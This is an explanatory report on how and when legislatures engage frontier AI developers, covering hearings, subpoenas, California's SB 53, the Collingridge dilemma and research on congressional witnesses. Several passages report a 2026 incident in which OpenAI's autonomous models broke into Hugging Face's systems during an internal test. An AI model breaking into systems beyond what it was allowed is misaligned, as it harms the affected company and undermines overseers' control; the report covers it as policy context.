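# When legislatures engage with frontier AI developers, and what difference the timing makes

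## What legislatures can do, and what counts as early

Legislatures deal with AI companies to find out what the companies are doing and to make rules for them. This report covers frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In late 2026 they include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, along with Anthropic and Google. Engagement means any formal contact in which legislators seek information or commitments from such a company, whether or not a law follows.

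Calls for lawmakers to act "early" on AI are common but imprecise. Lawmakers can question a company early without ever passing a law, or pass a law early and get it wrong. "Early" also needs a reference point, because a hearing may come long before a disaster but well after the public has started using the product.

What counts as "frontier" also changes, since the leading model of one year is ordinary the next, so legislators who want to bind the companies need a more stable definition. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to the law firm ZwillGen. The threshold uses computing power, which a regulator can check, as a proxy for capability, which is much harder to check. It will identify the right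 companies only as long as computing power tracks capability.

### Why legislators depend on the companies

Legislators can try a released chatbot or read a published paper, but a model still in testing exists only on its developer's computers, usually along with the test results and the logs of anything that went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its autonomous models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers store and share code, during an internal test. Members of both chambers wrote to the company with questions. In August, The Next Web pointed out that every fact they were asking about had come from OpenAI's own blog post.

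Outside checks were of limited help. Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the breach. According to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), Representative Greg Casar objected that OpenAI had hand-picked these investigators and given them six days of supervised access, and that they could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. OpenAI also gave House members only some of the internal incident logs they had requested, a week after the 24 August deadline.

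Developers' own knowledge is limited too, so they may be able to give a senator only a partial answer about why a model did something. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that AI agents now act too fast and too often for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

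Legislatures can avoid some of this dependence. SB 53 creates a system for reporting critical safety incidents and extends whistleblower protections, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, so some information should reach the state without a legislator having to ask for it. Congress had more in-house expertise until 1995, when a new Republican majority abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on emerging technologies. Ban, Park and You found in *How Are Politicians Informed?* that the committees that had relied most on Congress's internal sources then invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses, rather than calling more outside experts to make up the loss.

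### The four channels

The public hearing is the channel most people have seen. In Congress, a committee's chair calls the hearing and has the final say over who testifies, though chamber rules since 1970 have let the minority party call witnesses on at least one day. The hearing is open to the public and press unless the committee votes to close it. Hearings on the president's nominees and on the work of federal agencies follow the same basic rules, but two other types matter more for AI. Legislative hearings usually consider a specific bill, while exploratory hearings let members learn about a subject without one. *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, notes that a committee may hold a legislative hearing before anyone has introduced a bill.

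Any senator may administer an oath to witnesses, but most committees rarely ask for one at legislative hearings and keep it for investigations and confirmations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee is an exception, and by custom swears in its witnesses. Whether or not witnesses are sworn in, Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of an open session within 21 business days, and they usually print the hearing later with any material members have added. The Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the printed record of a May 2023 hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, runs to more than 1,480 pages, over 1,200 of which are a single report from one advocacy group.

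A closed forum is a meeting between legislators and invited outsiders that excludes the public and press. A party leader, a chair or an ordinary member can convene one, and because it is not a committee meeting, the committee rules on openness and transcripts do not apply. Participants take no oath, and the public learns only what they choose to share. A committee that closes one of its own sessions, by contrast, must keep a transcript or recording unless a majority votes otherwise. Smaller private meetings work much like closed forums. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia were due to see Senator Mark Warner within days of the Hugging Face breach. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* describes informal contacts and voluntary briefings as the "unseen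 but predominant" part of congressional investigations, so a count of hearings will understate the amount of engagement.

In a written consultation, a ministry, the European Commission or a parliamentary committee publishes a plan or a list of questions and invites replies by a deadline. The request is public, and the replies usually are too. They become the record, but they are not given under oath. Congress has no fixed stage of this kind for its bills, although federal agencies take written comments when they draft regulations. The closest equivalent in Congress is the written material submitted in connection with a hearing. After the May 2023 hearing, Altman answered written questions from four senators. Stability AI, a developer that had no witness at the hearing, put its views on the record by letter.

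These three channels are normally voluntary, while the fourth is compelled testimony or documents. Committees still prefer to ask first, often by letter, because a company that cooperates is quicker to deal with than one that resists. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Altman in September 2026 with 16 questions about the Hugging Face breach and a deadline of 1 October. Such a letter has no legal force, unlike a subpoena, which is an order to testify or hand over documents. Most House committee chairs can issue subpoenas on their own authority. Senate chairs need the senior minority member's agreement or a vote, except for the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee.

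Frontier developers have already received such orders. In November 2025 the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, Jim Jordan, subpoenaed Altman for information about OpenAI's dealings with foreign governments over their online-speech rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). As this example shows, chairs can use subpoenas to pursue whatever subjects interest them, which may not include safety.

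Compelled testimony may be public or private. At a deposition, a witness answers under oath behind closed doors, often to committee lawyers, and the committee normally keeps a transcript or recording that it can release later. The threat of a subpoena can produce a very similar interview. In November 2026 three House chairs gave Nvidia's Jensen Huang a day to agree to a private interview "or a subpoena will be issued", according to a letter quoted in The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026). Huang, who runs a chipmaker and not a frontier developer, then answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours. Compulsion does not guarantee answers, however. One of the chairs complained afterwards that the most common replies were "I do not recall" and "I don't know", according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about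 national security* (2026).

Enforcement is slow, too. A person who willfully defies a subpoena commits a misdemeanor that carries up to a year in prison. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and a conviction may not produce the documents. A civil suit can produce them if the court finds the demand valid. The demand must also serve a legislative purpose. Courts interpret this requirement broadly, but a committee may not use a subpoena to put a company on trial.

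### From engagement to law

None of these channels requires anyone to legislate. A committee does not have to draft a bill after a hearing, and in most cases it can advance a bill without holding one.

A bill that advances normally goes first to a committee, which may amend it (the "markup") and then report it to the full chamber. The chamber debates the bill and votes on it; in the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. The other chamber must pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Bills that have not passed both chambers when a two-year Congress ends lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them to try again.

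Mother Jones reported in September 2026 that most proposals to regulate AI had not come to a vote in committee. Sponsors sometimes try to attach their proposals to bills that are likely to pass sooner. That autumn, lawmakers were trying to add controls on chip exports to a defence bill that had to pass by the end of the year, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Senator Dick Durbin, who then chaired the Judiciary Committee, told the May 2023 hearing that the Senate's founders meant it to "slow things down". A week earlier, the committee had approved four bills on the abuse of children through social media, a problem that Durbin said had gone almost two decades without attention.

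In the European Union, the Commission drafts the law, usually after a consultation, and the elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers must then agree on a text. In the United Kingdom, the government writes most bills and largely controls the timetable in the House of Commons, so a company's best chance to shape a rule often comes before Parliament sees it.

### Three clocks

Legislators can be early in three senses. They can act before a technology is widely used, before it does serious harm, or before companies and users have committed themselves to one design. After that commitment, a rule requiring a different design would force companies to rebuild products and users to change habits. This third sense underlies the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to steer when its effects are least known.

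ChatGPT shows how widely measures of timing can differ. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and Altman testified 167 days later, on 16 May 2023. That was late relative to widespread use, which had put the subject on the senators' agenda. Hawley said at the hearing that they could not have held it a year before, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness".

Whether the same hearing was early relative to serious harm depends on the harm. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, urged Congress to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real", but minutes earlier he had listed harms that people had already "seen", including voice-cloning fraud, housing discrimination and deepfakes. The hearing was late for those harms, but it came more than three years before the one that alarmed senators in 2026, an AI system breaking into another company's computers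 on its own.

The third clock is harder to read. Senator Blumenthal cited social media as a warning, saying Congress had missed its chance to act. AI's design was still changing long after 2023. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that two years earlier the technology was best known for research help and image generation, whereas the leading models now carry out long tasks by themselves. May 2023 therefore looks early for rules about autonomous agents, but less clearly so for rules about chatbots, which the public had already taken to.

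OpenAI first appeared in the Senate years before 2023. Its co-founder Greg Brockman testified on 30 November 2016, six years to the day before ChatGPT came out, at what Route Fifty (2016) said was billed as the first congressional hearing on AI. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he called it "an important first opportunity" for senators to understand the subject. The hearing was early for ChatGPT by every measure. Brockman asked for more public funding of basic research, and it is hard to see what rule for chatbots a senator could have drafted that day, with no such product to examine.

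### Engaging and legislating

Early contact with AI developers does not by itself lead to early law. A 2024 report by a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but Congress did little to follow it up, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Ten years after Brockman's testimony, the main national arrangement between the leading AI companies and the US government was a voluntary accord with President Trump, signed in September 2026.

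California enacted a law on its second attempt. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill on frontier models, and convened a working group, which reported in June 2025. SB 53 followed that September. An analysis for the California Assembly called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool.

California legislated after the public had taken up chatbots and about ten months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. These dates don't show whether it legislated well. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Mother Jones that state laws of this type largely call for companies to write their own safety plan and then follow it. The breach happened after California had enacted SB 53, but that is weak evidence against the law, since legislators wanted developers to disclose more and did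 not forbid them to run risky tests.

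## The choice between acting early and waiting for evidence

David Collingridge of Aston University gave the timing problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is new, its makers can change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify the change. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Sollie, *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*).

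Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 people could still have changed its design and use without much trouble, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. A British Royal Commission had tried to identify the car's risks two years earlier, and Chesterman's *When to Regulate AI* reports that it worried most about the dust cars threw up. Today the harms are plain, and transport produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, but so much else depends on the car that changing it means changing many other things too, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks* stresses that entrenchment is also political, because by the time regulators understand the harm, businesses and users have a stake in the technology and will defend it.

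Advocates of early regulation often cite the dilemma, although the half about how hard it is to predict a technology's effects early on counts against them. Collingridge gave up on prediction and recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, describes several ways he proposed to do this, such as keeping a range of technical options available and preferring many small installations to a few very large ones. He accepted that this flexibility is usually expensive.

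Croy objects that the advice defeats itself, because people who can't foresee a technology's harms can't work out how much flexibility is worth keeping. In 1908 no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes, because no one knew that they needed monitoring. Croy also answers the objection, arguing that ignorance is rarely complete. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car, and most technologies fall in between.

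*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety rules and finds the dilemma real but less disabling than Collingridge suggested. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new factory process, for example, may emit a pollutant that regulators already know how to measure and limit. Risks are harder to manage when they come from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits general-purpose AI well. But some of AI's harms are familiar too. Using a cloned voice to steal money is fraud, and legislators can address it without predicting how AI will develop.

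Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, considered the same problem in terms of power. Winner (1980) argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that people have the most room to choose "the very first time a particular instrument, system, or technique is introduced". After that, equipment, investment and habit fix the choice in place. He compared new technologies to legislation because both set a framework that later generations have to live in, and he thought new technologies deserved the same care as laws.

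Winner's most relevant example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed with public money. The machine cost more than $50,000 and suited only large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner thought the people who made the early decisions had more power, and often more awareness of what was going on, than the people who lost their work, but he did not think anyone had plotted the outcome.

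Winner distinguished the decision to adopt a technology from later decisions about its design, and his examples show that the later ones can matter a great deal. Engineers added electronic sorters to the harvester after farms had adopted it, and this changed who gained from it. In the 1970s disabled Americans won changes to buses, buildings and pavements that had shut them out for decades. Late correction is therefore possible, but people may be harmed before it comes. Winner's claim is about how much freedom people have at the start, not how much they know. It is a good argument for legislators to engage with developers while they are settling a design, and a weaker one for legislating immediately.

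### The case for waiting

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argued for waiting in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, written while California's legislature was still considering SB 1047. He called the bill, which Governor Newsom later vetoed, premature, arguing that it would not have applied to any model then available to the public and that legislators guessing at future dangers would probably guess wrong. He thought evidence of real danger, if it came, would allow a more precise bill and push the federal government to act. He considered the federal government better suited than California to regulate frontier AI. He also worried about the precedent, because he expected many promising technologies in the next decade and did not want legislators to regulate each one on speculation.

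Supporters of the bill replied that waiting for evidence would mean waiting too long. Ball answered that they had to believe three things at once. The first was that models would leap from doing little harm to doing catastrophic harm, which the bill put at around $500 million in damage. The second was that nobody would control those models, whether because a developer published one for anyone to run, because a developer failed to police one on its own servers, or because a hostile group built one. The third was that governments would remain indifferent for the 6 to 18 months in which this happened.

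Ball found the sudden leap the most believable of the three. On control, he pointed out that companies such as OpenAI watch how customers use their models and can cut off those who misuse them. On indifference, he recalled how quickly governments took control of daily life during the pandemic. Federal officials could also use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president wide powers over industry, to seize a developer's computers if necessary.

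The case against waiting doesn't require everything on this list. A government can pay close attention and still act too slowly, even if capability doesn't jump suddenly. If a country needs three years to hire and equip a regulator, a danger that grows steadily over 18 months will arrive before the regulator is ready.

The 2026 breach of Hugging Face also bears on Ball's second point, which was mainly about customers who misuse a model. No customer was involved in the breach. The evidence on his third point is mixed. Congress was not indifferent, since it questioned OpenAI, but its questions led at most to a voluntary accord.

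### Bills about systems that do not yet exist

Ball's complaint that SB 1047 covered no public model is part of a wider objection to legislating early, which Leicht (2024) sets out in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*. First, advocates who want strict rules now have to describe a frightening future, and if the danger is slow to arrive, legislators may discount the next warning. He thought this had already happened with AI-assisted bioweapons. Some policymakers had come away with a greater sense of urgency than the evidence supported, and the advocates lost credibility when studies suggested that the risk was still limited. Second, companies face the paperwork at once, while the benefit is a disaster that does not happen years later, so the law gains opponents faster than supporters.

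Critics have also long complained that people who call for early control rarely explain what legislators should do. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) found their solutions incoherent or missing. That criticism was fair for much academic writing, but it doesn't apply to SB 1047, which contained obligations specific enough for its opponents to attack.

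The examples critics use against early regulation do not quite prove their point, because they show that rules for existing systems can age just as badly as rules for imagined ones. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, note that the first draft of the European Union's AI Act, from 2021, runs to more than 100 pages without using the words "large language model" or "generative". The draft also placed no limits on AI agents that act independently. It missed these things because it addressed the worries of 2021, chiefly discrimination and surveillance. Similarly, the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 dealt with home taping just before the personal computer made most of it obsolete.

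Lawmakers added provisions on general-purpose models to the European draft before they passed the Act, so starting early gave them a text to amend when the technology changed. A legislature that enacts its first version has a harder time adapting the law to such changes.

Leicht's argument depends on danger increasing fairly smoothly, with smaller incidents alerting people along the way. He concedes that it is less persuasive if capabilities jump without warning. Ball found such a jump the most believable part of his opponents' case, so the strongest arguments for waiting share this weakness.

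### The case against waiting

Legislators who wait for evidence usually also delay building the institutions that would use it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that building these institutions takes years. A government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share results, and draft legal powers that courts will uphold. If it starts only when the danger is unmistakable, it may be too late for a measured response.

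They add that people are bad at judging exponential growth. In early 2020 epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu. The International Energy Agency predicted for more than a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing at about 25% a year. If AI improves in the same way, legislators who wait until the trend is obvious will have less time to act than they expect.

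Ball's pandemic example shows that governments can act within weeks, but not that they act well when they do. Officials in a hurry have to rely on the staff, information and powers they already have. Winter and Bullock expect an unprepared government to regulate harshly or incompetently once it becomes alarmed, which should concern the companies as much as anyone.

Some people go further and want strict rules immediately, such as a licensing regime that would let companies build only systems already shown to be safe. They often invoke the precautionary principle, which in its strongest form forbids any risky activity until its proponents prove it harmless. They may argue that even a small chance of human extinction outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that other countries would continue the research, and that AI might itself prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic. As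 a precedent for the first point, Chesterman notes that after the United States restricted stem cell research in 2001, its scientists fell behind their foreign counterparts. This reply is strongest against a ban or a very heavy rule and has little force against a law requiring a company to report its test results.

Rivalry between countries can also make waiting less useful. Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that measures taken in the name of national security, such as export controls, distort what regulators can learn from other countries. A legislature that waits to learn from foreign mistakes may therefore learn less than it expects.

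### Preparing first

Winter and Bullock recommend a course between these positions, which they call radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and spend freely on the ability to regulate well later. Developers would have to publish some information about how they handle risk and give the more sensitive material to a government office. The law would protect employees who report serious dangers. Governments would test models themselves, hire many more technical experts than their present duties require, and help developers guard their models against theft.

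The burden on companies could be small. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required developers of the most advanced systems to report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but did not oppose the basic idea. The department abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, which suggests that capacity built on a presidential order can be lost when a new president takes office.

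Leicht reached a similar view through a different argument. He thought that advocates had spent too much political capital on binding rules in 2023 and 2024, and that government institutes for testing AI were the best thing to come out of those years. The institutes had met less resistance than regulation, and they could build credibility before legislators needed their advice. He also noted the same vulnerability, that the American institute's tie to the Biden order had made it a political target.

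The middle course answers part of Ball's case. He wanted legislators to act on evidence, but they don't automatically receive evidence about an unreleased model, and a reporting rule is a way to get it. The middle course also fits Collingridge's advice to keep options open. Croy's question about price still applies, though. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money and effort, and they accept a 95% chance that a given measure will be wasted. They can justify that only because they assume a real possibility that within ten years AI will transform society on the scale of the industrial revolution. A reader who doubts that assumption should still want some preparation, but less of it.

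Supporters of immediate strict rules object that information and staff do not stop a dangerous model, since a government can know exactly what is wrong and have no legal power to intervene. One partial remedy is the if-then rule, which legislators pass in advance but which takes effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model showing a certain dangerous ability in a test. This gets some of the slow work of legislation done before an emergency, but legislators still have to make some predictions to choose the right trigger.

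Critics of government power worry instead that officials who acquire new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of this concern. They also rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies, which protects against misuse only if the politicians do it well.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these arguments trade off. The numbers are invented for this report and do not estimate the value of any real law.

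Let H be the harm that would occur with no rule, and L the share of it that a rule could still prevent. Let q be the chance that the rule is well aimed. A well-aimed rule prevents L × H. A badly aimed one prevents nothing and imposes a cost, C. The expected value of the rule is then:

q × L × H − (1 − q) × C

In this example, H is 100 and C is 20. If legislators act now, they know little but can still prevent most of the harm, so q is 0.4 and L is 0.9. If they wait, q rises to 0.8 but L falls to 0.5. The last two rows of the table show how contact with developers might change the value of acting now.

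| Choice | q | L | Harm prevented − cost of error | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.4 | 0.9 | 36 − 12 | 24 |
| Wait | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40 − 4 | 36 |
| Act now, after useful early engagement | 0.55 | 0.9 | 49.5 − 9 | 40.5 |
| Act now, after one-sided advice | 0.3 | 0.9 | 27 − 14 | 13 |

On these numbers, waiting is better, 36 against 24, but only while L, the share of harm that a later rule can still prevent, is above 0.35. In these terms, Ball argues that L will fall slowly and q will rise a lot. Winter and Bullock argue that L may fall faster than it seems to, because a government without staff or legal powers cannot prevent harm that a prepared one could.

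Early engagement changes the result if it improves the legislators' aim. Acting now is as good as waiting when q is about 0.51, and better when q is 0.55. One-sided advice worsens their aim and lowers the value of acting now to 13. A legislature given such advice would have done better to wait or to consult someone else.

A good case for meeting developers early doesn't necessarily support legislating early, because early engagement may also improve a later rule. If what legislators learn now raises the later q from 0.8 to 0.9, waiting is worth 43 and is again the better option.

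The size of the harm matters less than one might expect. With H at 1,000, waiting is the better choice as long as L stays above 0.44, a somewhat stricter condition than before. A larger harm makes the damage from a bad rule small by comparison, but it also raises the value of a well-aimed rule, whether it passes early or late.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula adds up harm and weighs it against costs, but an average is a poor guide when some of the harm is irreversible. A legislature can carry on if it loses a little on most bets and wins on a few, but not if one of the losses is a catastrophe from which society cannot recover. *Social Control of Technological Risks* similarly notes that regulators have often let pollution grow and then caught up with it, which counts as success only if nature does not collapse in the meantime.

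The economists Bryan and Teodoridis generally prefer to make companies pay for harm after it happens, because bans can cut off useful experiments. But they cite a theoretical result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman for harms that are irreversible and likely to strike several industries together. If the government cannot set a suitable tax for each industry, it may do best to keep AI out of the riskiest ones, such as nuclear power, until there is evidence from its use in safer ones. In effect, the government acts early only where a mistake would be permanent.

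Under the formula, legislators also get only one attempt. Suppose they could act now and, if the rule turns out to be poorly targeted, take the loss of 20 and then pass the better-informed rule they would have waited for. Acting now would then be worth 45.6, compared with 36 for waiting. Acting now remains the better choice as long as they manage to replace a poorly targeted rule in more than about 56% of cases.

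It is doubtful that a real legislature would do so. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and they find that regulation tends to be harder to change than people expect. In nuclear power, researchers in the 1950s were exploring dozens of reactor designs, but by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Bryan and Teodoridis blame this policy for the dominance of a design that even experts of the time did not consider the most promising. This bad rule did much more than a fixed amount of harm, because it shaped the technology that came after.

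Legislators can avoid some of these difficulties by writing a rule that an agency may update. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and if it had become law, changing that threshold would have required another bill. The threshold was sensible in the summer of 2024. In January 2025, however, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, but Winter and Bullock are right that the threshold was outdated within months.

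Earlier versions of SB 1047 had a definition that officials could update more easily. Winter and Bullock think the legislature probably added the fixed sum to reassure start-ups that the law would never reach them. An updatable rule can keep serving its purpose as the technology changes, but small companies cannot be sure they will stay exempt, and voters have less say over the unelected officials who update it.

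## How committee hearings gather information

Early engagement can improve a rule only if legislators learn from it. In the US Congress, much of the learning that takes place in public happens in committee hearings, which political scientists have studied in more detail than the other ways legislators learn.

### From invitation to printed record

The chair first decides the subject of a hearing. Committee staff then look for witnesses and often interview them before the chair invites them. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, according to the Congressional Research Service, but a committee may decide to invite only people who share one view. Some committees have rules that encourage a range of views. The Senate Finance Committee, for example, tells its staff to aim for a balance of views early in a hearing and lets every member choose witnesses.

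Congress probably loses more information when staff choose witnesses than at any later step. The record lists only the people who testified, not those the staff rejected or had never heard of. In a technical field, staff also need to know enough to judge whether an expert who sounds confident is actually good.

The minority party's right to a day of its own witnesses is a partial remedy. In the Senate, a majority of the minority party's committee members must request that day before the hearing ends. They rarely do so formally, because the majority usually agrees to invite their witnesses after some negotiation, and the Congressional Research Service calls the rule a "backstop". Even when the minority invokes it, the chair sets the date and format, and the committee can refuse testimony that strays from the announced subject. At a hearing on AI and national security, for example, the minority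 could call a witness on AI and employment, but the committee could refuse to hear that testimony. Because the right belongs to a party, it also does not guarantee a dissenting witness when the two parties agree.

Senate witnesses must normally submit written testimony at least a day before they speak. House rules require it in advance "to the extent practicable", and committees may set their own deadlines, such as two days (House Rules Committee Democrats, 2011). The written statement can hold far more detail than the spoken one, but a member who receives it the day before has little time to check it with anyone else. Committees generally limit witnesses to a brief oral summary so that members can use the time for questions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings*.

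Every member of a House committee may question each witness for five minutes. The Senate has no general limit, but some Senate committees have adopted the same one (Congressional Research Service, 2017). The five minutes include the witness's answers, so a long answer leaves less time for further questions, and the next member may change the subject. Twenty members could question a witness for 100 minutes in total without any of them pursuing a point for more than five. House committees can also let selected members question a witness for longer, up to an hour divided equally between the parties (Congressional Research Service, 2017), which would suit a technical subject better.

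Members may ask questions supplied by interest groups. The House Democrats' guide warns that this may make a member look "scripted by lobbyists", but adds that such groups often understand an issue better than the average member does. It also recommends asking one witness to respond to what another has written. This is an easy way to test a developer's claims, as long as the committee has invited someone who knows enough to dispute them.

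After a hearing, members often send written questions, and the committee may print the answers with the transcript. The answers can supply detail that didn't fit into the five-minute turns. But the witness has time to draft a careful reply, perhaps with a lawyer, and nobody can interrupt if it is vague. House committees generally print their hearings but don't have to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*.

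### Who testifies

The fullest evidence on who gets invited comes from Ban and colleagues, who assembled records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They classified witnesses by the organisation they represented, because a committee knows this when it sends an invitation, while a witness's ideology or expertise is harder to establish. They listed more than a million organisation names from sources such as lobbying registrations and political donors' employers, sorted the names into 18 types, and matched them to the witnesses, partly by hand. About 3% of witnesses had no recorded affiliation.

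Federal officials made up 25% of the rest, far more than any other type. State and local governments supplied 10.6% and private citizens 2.8%. Eight types, including farming groups, courts and religious bodies, supplied less than 2% each, and the table further down gives the other types. The number of witnesses Congress hears peaked in the late 1970s, when the House heard 29,665 in one two-year Congress, and has since fallen to about a fifth of its peak.

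The researchers also tried to measure how much "analytical" information witnesses contributed, meaning claims about a policy that someone could check and show to be false, rather than anecdote and personal experience. Using House transcripts from 1997 to 2016, they calculated the share of each witness's testimony that matched a list of 134 word stems and symbols, such as "data", "cost", "risk" and the percent sign. To check this measure, two research assistants compared pairs of paragraphs and chose the more analytical one. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.6 with the measure, which is decent but far from perfect agreement.

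Officials and researchers scored highest, while private citizens and religious groups scored lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923.

This method scores statements by their vocabulary, so a witness can score highly without giving much information. One of the highest-scoring short statements came from a witness who was only asking whether someone meant "higher costs overall". The method also scores a false statistic as highly as a true one, which matters for testimony from frontier developers because their figures may describe tests that no outsider has seen.

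### Hearings with and without a bill

The type of hearing affects who gets invited. Ban and colleagues compared about 31,000 legislative hearings in the House, some on a specific bill and some held without one, controlling for committee, subject and Congress. Hearings on a bill had about two more witnesses, who came from a wider mix of organisations. The average across all hearings was 9.8 witnesses.

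| Witness type | Share of all witnesses, 1960–2018 (%) | Average share at House legislative hearings (%) | Difference when the hearing is on a bill (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal officials | 25.0 | 34.8 | −7.6 |
| Congress itself, such as its budget office | 9.8 | 7.7 | +6.2 |
| Membership associations | 9.4 | 7.8 | +3.1 |
| Corporations | 8.9 | 8.1 | −1.6 |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5 | 9.3 | −1.9 |
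| Nonprofits | 7.5 | 6.7 | +0.8 |
| Trade associations | 6.5 | 5.7 | +1.9 |
| Labor unions | 2.3 | 2.2 | +0.6 |

The researchers propose that a chair who has not yet committed to a bill wants to learn how to write one, so invites officials and academics. Once a bill exists, committee members want to know who will support or oppose it, and large membership groups can tell them. The pattern fits this account, although the data show only who was invited, not why.

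Corporations are somewhat more likely to testify at exploratory hearings, when a committee is still working out what the problem is, while unions and membership groups are more likely to testify once there is draft legislation to debate. The witness list for an early hearing on AI therefore deserves close attention, because people who may lose from the technology can join the discussion late.

The type of hearing seems to affect what members hear much less than it affects who testifies. The combined share of witnesses who are officials or researchers is 9.5 percentage points lower at bill hearings than at exploratory ones. Even if private citizens took all those places, the average witness would use only about three fewer analytical words. After adjustment for witness type, analytical words made up a slightly higher share of testimony at bill hearings than at exploratory ones, though this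 may be partly because "bill" is counted as an analytical word.

Party politics also affects who testifies. When the president's party did not control the House, officials' share of witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points, while the share from think tanks and universities rose by 2.2 points and the share from Congress's own staff and members rose by about one. This drop was concentrated in subjects the president had made a priority. Committees seem to have turned down some of the best-informed witnesses because they worked for a president of the other party.

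The same three political scientists, Ban, Park and You, develop this argument in their book *Hearings on the Hill* (2024). They contend that close competition between the parties gives party leaders and interest groups opportunities to control what Congress learns. In *How Congress Gathers Information* (2025), a summary of the book, they describe hearings as "carefully curated forums" but reject the idea that hearings are only theatre, because members also have to write laws that work.

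### What happened when Congress closed its technology office

Ban and colleagues used the 1995 closure of the Office of Technology Assessment to test how Congress's own expertise affects its use of outside expertise. Congress created the office in 1972 and allowed committees, but not individual members, to request its reports. Some committees used it much more than others. Between 1990 and 1995, the House committees on energy and commerce and on science requested 55 reports, while the small business committee requested one.

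The researchers compared these two heavy users with the other House committees over three Congresses before the closure and three after it, so anything that affected all committees equally should cancel out. Before 1995 the two groups had followed similar trends. Relative to the other committees, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities at the two committees was down 4.6 points in the first Congress after the closure, 1.7 in the second and 3.7 in the third. These witnesses had averaged 7.3% of the total before the closure, so even the smallest drop amounts to about a quarter of that share.

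A committee needs some expertise of its own to make good use of outside experts. The committees probably called fewer researchers because they no longer had the office's staff to help them find scientists and judge between competing opinions.

Only two committees were heavy users, so anything else that changed for them in 1995 could distort the test's result. The new Republican majority also cut every committee's staff at the same time, which may have hurt technical committees more than others. The researchers tracked the number of witnesses and the share from research bodies, but these measures don't show whether company witnesses replaced the missing experts. The evidence therefore supports the view that Congress became worse at finding independent experts, but it doesn't directly show that Congress became more dependent on industry.

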